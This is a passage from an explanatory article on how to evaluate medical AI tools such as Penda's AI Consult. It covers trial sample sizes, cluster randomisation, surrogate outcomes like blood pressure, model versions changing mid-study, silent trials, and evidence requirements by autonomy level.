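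University doctors who only read the notes preferred the revised plans, and the health workers liked the advice, but the doctors who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. With the model's advice, health workers ordered fewer malaria tests that came back negative but more such tests for the other two conditions, and they detected no more cases. If a health worker doesn't record a symptom, it is unavailable both to the model and to anyone who reads only the notes.

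The Nigerian health workers had different training from Penda's clinicians and used a different tool, so their results don't disprove the improvements at Penda. But they show that reviewers can prefer the AI-assisted version of a plan even when doctors who know the patient see almost no benefit. A drop in errors on paper is therefore weak evidence that patients are better off. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers on the Penda trial, told Epocrates, a clinical reference service, that turning better decisions into measurable patient benefit is "much more challenging".

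### How large does a trial have to be?

Serious events are rare in primary care. In the Penda trial, about 0.4% of patients without the tool died or went into hospital. By the standard sample-size formula, a trial would need about 110,000 patients to detect a fall from 0.4% to 0.3%, which is consistent with the trial team's estimate of more than 100,000.

Randomising groups of patients makes the problem worse. Penda randomised clinicians, because a clinician can't forget the tool's advice when the next patient walks in. Clinicians at the same clinic still talk to one another, though, and advice that spreads to the comparison group makes the tool look less useful than it is. Randomising whole clinics would prevent most of this, but patients at one clinic tend to have similar outcomes, so each extra patient there adds less information:

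*Effective number of patients = number of patients ÷ (1 + (patients per group − 1) × ICC)*

Here the ICC measures how alike outcomes are within a group, and 0 means they are no more alike than outcomes from different groups. If the ICC is 0.01, the 9,347 patients in the trial's main analysis would provide about as much information as 4,900 independent patients when divided among 103 clinicians, but only about as much as 1,400 when divided among 16 clinics. Randomising by clinic therefore suits large networks better. A smaller network could introduce the tool at its clinics in random order and compare each clinic's results before and after, adjusting for trends that affect all the clinics.

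Measuring blood pressure instead of strokes can reduce the number of patients a trial needs much further. Everyone treated for high blood pressure can provide a reading after eight weeks, but few will have a stroke in that time. If readings typically vary by 15 points between patients, a trial needs only about 1,800 people to detect an average difference of 2 points, before allowing for clustering. McKinney and colleagues describe a general trade-off in which outcomes that researchers can clearly attribute to the model tend to matter less than outcomes such as death, which have many other causes. Blood pressure is a reasonable compromise because lowering it is known to prevent strokes.

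### Models change before the results arrive

The main objection to long studies is that developers replace the model before anyone knows whether it helped. The Penda trial finished in July 2025 and appeared in print almost a year later. By then GPT-4o was old, and Agweyu and colleagues call their result a "temporal benchmark" instead of a fixed estimate of what such tools can do. The prospective studies that Zhang, Jeong and colleagues call for would face the same problem.

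One reply is to keep the trial running and change the model inside it. Penda designed AI Consult so that its model could be replaced, and a network could randomly give some clinicians the new model while others keep the current one. Penda's first study collected data on nearly 40,000 visits from routine records in 11 weeks. At that rate, a continuing trial would reach 100,000 visits in about six and a half months. Follow-up is the weak point, since only 39% of patients answered the call a week later.

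Another reply is that findings about people last longer than findings about models. A newer model may give better advice, but that advice will achieve little if it arrives after the patient has left for the pharmacy or if clinicians dismiss the alerts. Penda's lessons about timing and coaching should apply to the next model too. But clinicians might follow a better model more often, so the size of the effect could change in either direction.

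Hospitals could also use a silent trial to judge whether evidence about an old model applies to a new one. If the new model catches at least as many real mistakes as the old one, with no more false alarms, hospitals can reasonably expect similar benefits. This works only if the old model had a proven benefit, and AI Consult has not so far been shown to improve patients' health. It can also fail when the new model interacts differently with the rest of the system. In automated tests, AMIE's extra software generally improved the history-taking of Gemini 1.5 Flash, the model used in the three-visit study, but it did little or nothing for the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash.

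The objection is a good argument against waiting years for a verdict on a single version, but a poor one against studying patients at all. Without the Penda trial, people could easily have mistaken the drop in errors for proof of better health. McKinney and colleagues advise testing a locked version of a model, which the developer can't alter during the study. After that, a hospital needs to know when the version changes so that it can repeat at least the silent stage.

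### How much evidence does each role need?

A model that explains what blood pressure is needs less testing than one that changes a prescription. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) divides medical uses into four levels according to what the model may do. The table applies these levels to the woman with high blood pressure. Its last column suggests how McKinney and colleagues' tiers of evidence could fit each level.

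| Level | What the model may do | Example | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Explain, without personal advice | Explain what 164/98 means | Static tests of accuracy and clarity |
| L1 | Extract and organise information | List her past readings and drugs | The above, plus a silent trial on the hospital's own records |
| L2 | Recommend | Suggest replacing the amlodipine | The above, plus multi-visit tests, a staged rollout and a randomised trial |
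| L3 | Act under supervision | Draft the new prescription for a doctor to sign | The above, plus tests of its actions in the record system and continuous monitoring |

The requirements accumulate from level to level because the risks do. Ye and colleagues point out that each level inherits the unsolved problems of the levels below it. For example, a model that drafts prescriptions can still misread the list of drugs, and it then carries the mistake into a prescription form.

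The levels describe what a product is allowed to do, which may differ from how people use it. Someone who reads a general explanation that amlodipine can cause swollen ankles may stop taking the tablets. For a chatbot open to the public, a user trial like the one in Oxford is therefore worth running even at L0.

At L2 and L3, safety also depends on the person who checks the model's work. In the Nigerian study, health workers followed about a third of the model's recommendations, but they were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plans closer to the doctor's. In the Penda trial, experts considered only 28.4% of clinicians' decisions to follow or ignore red alerts justified. A hospital that relies on supervision could test it by adding known mistakes to a sample of drafts, outside live care, and counting how many its staff catch.
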